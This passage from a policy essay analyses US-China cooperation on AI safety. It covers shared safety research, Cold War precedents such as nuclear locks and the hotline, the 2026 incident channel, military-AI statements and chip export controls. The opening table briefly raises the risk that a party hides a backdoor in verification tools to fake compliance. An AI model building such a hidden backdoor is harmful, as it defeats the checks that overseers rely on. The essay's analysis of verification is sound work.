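| Verification | Proving how much compute a training run used | It confirms a claim without improving a model | One side hides a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | It writes down what both sides already know | A state bends the standard to favour its own companies |
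| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | Each side can see what the other does with it | The same machines and software can build stronger models |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's abilities | Measuring a model does not directly improve it | Testers reveal how to get the best performance out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation, but don't advise against the other two. They suggest that rivals develop verification tools openly and pay outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide.

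The ranking is based on reasoning about each area rather than a record of joint projects, and the study does not assess how much cooperation in each area would help. This omission matters most for evaluations, because the tests that are easiest to share have the least to do with war. Two governments can safely compare tests for biased or false answers, but a test of hacking ability may require knowledge of real weaknesses in their own networks.

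Much sharing of safety research does not require government involvement. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American papers on AI safety. Companies in both countries also publish some of their safety methods, which any rival can read. Moonshot published a measurement of how much removing hacking material weakened its model, and Anthropic published a description of its classifiers.

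### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice in the 1960s. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft. These locks kept a weapon from working until somebody entered a code, so a thief or a rogue officer could not use it. Washington had a reason to tell Moscow about the locks, because a Soviet weapon fired without permission would have killed Americans.

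Sharing information about the locks also carried risks. Technical details might help an enemy disable American weapons, and Soviet commanders who trusted their locks might spread their weapons more widely or keep them readier to fire. Even so, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, and the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs.

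Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), attribute the decision to the clear benefit to both sides and the simplicity of the early locks, which Americans could explain without revealing how the weapon worked. Engineers later built locks deep inside the warhead, and explaining those fully would have revealed much more about the weapon.

Like the locks, AI safety methods differ in how much a developer must reveal to share them. Anyone can explain the idea of removing hacking material from training data without handing over a model. A probe that reads one model's internal activity is more like a later lock, because a rival could not check or copy it exactly without access to the model. Rivals may therefore find it easier to share a method while it is new and simple.

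It is hard to tell how much the American disclosure changed Soviet weapons, since the Soviet government had its own reasons to control them tightly. The locks also probably made it easier for the United States to leave thousands of weapons in Europe, by calming fears about who could fire them. This is another example of risk compensation, but the locks were very likely worthwhile because unauthorised use was so dangerous.

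### Hotlines and rules at sea

Rivals can also make an accident less likely to start a war, without sharing technology. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) suggests judging the recent agreements as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate, so that neither escalates by mistake.

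The best-known example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, important messages took hours to send, translate and decode, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, resorted to broadcasting one over the radio. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, which operators tested every hour. They first put it to serious use during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were joining the war.

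A message like this works only if an innocent government is more likely to send it than a guilty one. Suppose AI agents from one country break into the other's power grid, and the victim thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the attack was deliberate. If an innocent government would send a warning 80 percent of the time, and a guilty one would fake a warning 10 percent of the time, then receiving a warning should lower that estimate to 3 percent, and receiving none should raise it to 53 percent.

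A hotline therefore makes silence more alarming. This is a particular problem for AI, because a company usually learns what its agents have done before its government does. If the company keeps quiet for a week, its government sends no warning and looks guilty, though it is innocent. A warning is more convincing if it contains something the victim can check, such as the addresses the agents are using or an offer to shut them down.

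The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 set rules for how American and Soviet ships behaved near each other. Their warships had spent years shadowing and harassing one another, and in May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS *Walker*, collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals, and stop aiming guns and missiles at the other side in mock attacks. The two navies met every year to go over complaints.

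The naval agreement did not limit how many ships either side could build. The day after it was ready for signature in Moscow, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT accords, which limited missiles and which both sides monitored by satellite. Arms control agreements like SALT restrict the weapons themselves, so each side needs a way to catch cheating. The naval rules needed much less checking, because a captain knows at once when another ship has come too close.

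Crisis rules work only if governments are willing to follow them. In 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage. China has sometimes refused to use its existing communication channels with the United States. It suspended several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have also worried that crisis rules would let American ships and aircraft operate near China at less risk.

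### From Lima to Shenzhen

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and made the first agreement between the two countries' leaders on military AI, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Bucknall and colleagues describe this as also an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, but the sentence Lonergan quotes covers only the decision to use the weapons. A government could follow it and still use AI to detect missiles, assess an attack and recommend a response. A president with six minutes to act on an AI system's warning would still make the decision, but might have little time to question the warning.

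Talks between officials progressed more slowly. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety when Donald Trump visited Beijing two years later. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

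On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Xi then visited Washington, where the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. They also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That promise attracted less attention than the AI channel but could matter more, because officers are the people most likely to misread a sudden military movement.

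Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He counted this among the trip's main achievements.

The Chinese account of the meeting contains no such agreement. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, the Xinhua reporters 杨 and 王 (2026) report that Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI, so that it always stays under human control. They do not mention military uses of AI.

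| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue, September | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions, and no autonomous major military action | AI always under human control, with no mention of military action |

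ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two September texts together, and they match closely except for the date and the name for the technology. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Beijing's text uses "AI", as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In the Shenzhen report by 杨 and 王, the Chinese words for "super intelligence" appear only in the summary of Trump's remarks, which lists it with farm products and energy as a field for cooperation. Xi brings up AI as a danger to guard against. The difference in names could cause confusion if the two governments ever negotiated a limit on superintelligence in the older, narrower sense.

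The difference over military AI is more serious. China may have agreed in private and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have described a friendly conversation as something firmer. Without a common text, neither government can cite a written commitment that the other has broken.

Bessent's wording also leaves a lot open. He spoke once of "any" military decision and another time only of "major" military action. He also said that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". An officer who orders a thousand drones into the air would satisfy that rule, even if the drones then chose every target themselves. Being involved is also weaker than being in control, since a tired officer who approves a machine's recommendations every ten seconds is involved in every decision. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*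 that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

Governments might have trouble checking even a precise promise, because an outsider can't see whether a person or a program gave an order. They could still make the promise useful by describing their procedures to each other, such as who must approve an attack and what happens when communications fail. This confidence-building measure would not require either side to open its command posts to inspection.

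### Whether the November talks took place

By early December, there was no public record of a separate session of the new dialogue in November. On 8 October, China's foreign ministry would not say when the first meeting would be or whether senior officials would attend, and told a reporter to ask the responsible department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from the financial news site 华尔街见闻. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still to come.

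The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and either government could count that as the promised exchange. Bessent had said on 10 November that the meeting would advance the dialogue. But a brief conversation between presidents can't settle how an alert system should work. Officials also use the word "dialogue" loosely. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the first one had already taken place in September, as part of the trade talks in the United States.

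The two governments have disclosed even less about the incident channel. They have not said what kind of incident calls for an alert, who will answer, or what the other side should do next. EconoTimes reports that Bessent wants either country to be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its models, but "serious" could mean many things. A threshold set too low will produce so many alerts that officials stop paying attention, while one set too high will delay warnings until the damage is obvious, when they are least convincing.

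The two countries may also disagree about what counts as a dangerous incident. Lonergan points out that China sees AI as a risk to the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. If an American chatbot spread banned political material in China, Beijing might call that a security incident, while Washington would call it free speech. The governments could start with cases they clearly agree on, such as an AI agent from one country breaking into the other's hospitals or power stations.

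A common definition would be an easy place to begin, because it is one of the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider suitable for rivals. Bessent's other proposal, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), is harder. He expects the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. They could do this safely if they discussed general procedure, such as how long to test and who should do it. But if they compared their best hacking tests, each would learn what the other thinks its models can do and how to get better performance from its own.

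Some supporters in Washington, including former officials who spoke to Chow, value the talks because they would give the United States insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for persuading sceptics in Congress, but Chinese officials can read it too. If they conclude that the Americans come mainly to gather intelligence, they will send people who know very little.

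### Competition in the same weeks

Both governments are still trying to win the AI race. Lonergan quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Bessent himself wants American laboratories to stay ahead, because he sees their lead as the best defence against Chinese models that attackers are already using.

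The United States and China also disagree about who should make the rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. A year later, beside Xi in Washington, Trump still resisted new curbs while Xi urged safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump argues that slowing down would help China catch up.

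China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and says it is willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). This sounds cooperative, but it also suits China's interests. China would have more influence over UN rules than over rules made in Washington, and it can call for human control of AI without slowing its own development.

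On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. The same day, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry responded to an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains, saying that nobody should divide AI along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The meeting went ahead anyway, which suggests that both governments can keep talking while they compete, at least when relations are otherwise good.

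*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the September talks left out chip controls. This separation was deliberate. It protected a modest agreement on incidents from a much larger dispute, but it also meant that the negotiators did not discuss the measure that most affects how fast China can build AI.

### Export controls and the time for safety

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it has changed the limits several times. According to Bessent, Nvidia's H200, now the company's second tier, is the best chip Chinese buyers can get with a licence. The November rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, which they can use to train models without importing chips.

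Supporters argue that the controls preserve time for safety work. If Chinese developers are six months behind and a chip shortage slows their work by a quarter, they would need eight months to reach today's American level. The Americans could spend the extra two months on testing and repairs and still be ahead. The controls gain this time without making American laboratories hurry, and they also limit how many copies of a model China can run.

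Opponents say that the controls push China to develop its own replacements for American chips. If so, the United States would gain time at first but lose it later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without controls China would have 100 units of compute, growing by 50 percent a year. With controls it has only 40, but it invests so heavily in its own factories that its compute doubles every year. After three years it has 320 units instead of about 338, and after four years 640 instead of 506. In this example, the controls help if the most dangerous period comes within about three years and backfire if it comes later.

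Some evidence supports the opponents' view. Bessent has noticed "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200 as the country builds its own supply of chips. Buyers who wanted only computing power would presumably take whatever they could get. But China is holding back even where Washington permits sales, which weakens the claim that looser controls would stop its drive for independence. Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the broad controls, so the controls probably sped up an existing plan.

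So far, supporters of the controls have the better evidence on timing. Huawei makes a small fraction of Nvidia's output, and a shortage of memory will limit it for some years. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If dangerous AI arrives before 2030, the controls will probably have slowed China more than they helped it.

Mistrust is harder to measure. A Chinese leader who reads that American officials are determined to win, then sees them cut off another source of chips, has reason to believe that talk of safety is a way to hold China back. The suspicion is mutual. Before the May summit, Kratsios accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Chip controls might therefore matter less to Beijing than the wider hostility, which lifting the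 controls would not remove.

The United States could also offer to sell China more chips in return for limits that inspectors could check. It would have to release the chips gradually, because it couldn't take them back if China broke the deal. The offer would lose value as Huawei's chips improved, and it would be worth little if American officials had already promised never to relax export controls.

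Controls that preserve the United States' lead over China reduce the danger from AI only if developers use the extra months for safety work. Trump treats the lead as something to keep, the companies' accord that he signed sets no speed limit, and the longest delay Anthropic has announced is measured in weeks. If developers don't use the lead for safety, the controls may strengthen the United States against China but do little to make its AI safer.

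### Fewer misunderstandings in a continuing race

The 2026 agreements could prevent one kind of disaster, in which a frightened government mistakes an accident for an attack and retaliates. A staffed channel with clear thresholds would make that less likely and would cost very little. The new dialogue also lets officials get to know each other before a crisis, which may help if their governments ever want to negotiate limits. In a joint paper, Shih and colleagues from both countries have already begun to work out how inspectors could check such limits.

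These benefits are still mostly potential. Nobody has publicly shown that the channel works, and China's record of ignoring calls in a crisis is a reason to doubt it. The promise about military AI is even weaker, since only one side has described it. It could make American commanders less careful if they wrongly assumed that Chinese weapons always waited for human approval.

A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could name the offices that will send and receive alerts, agree on a short list of incidents, and order a test. They could also publish one sentence on military AI in English and Chinese. None of these steps would reduce either country's capabilities, so it would be hard to blame the arms race if the two leaders didn't take them.

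Even a good channel between the United States and China would leave both countries free to build stronger models and deploy more agents, and more agents mean more accidents. Suppose there are five serious incidents a year, each with a 2 percent chance of causing a military confrontation, for an expected 0.1 confrontations a year. If the channel halves that chance but incidents triple to 15 a year, the expected number rises to 0.15. The channel still helps, because the figure would be 0.3 without it, but the two countries are in more danger than when they started.
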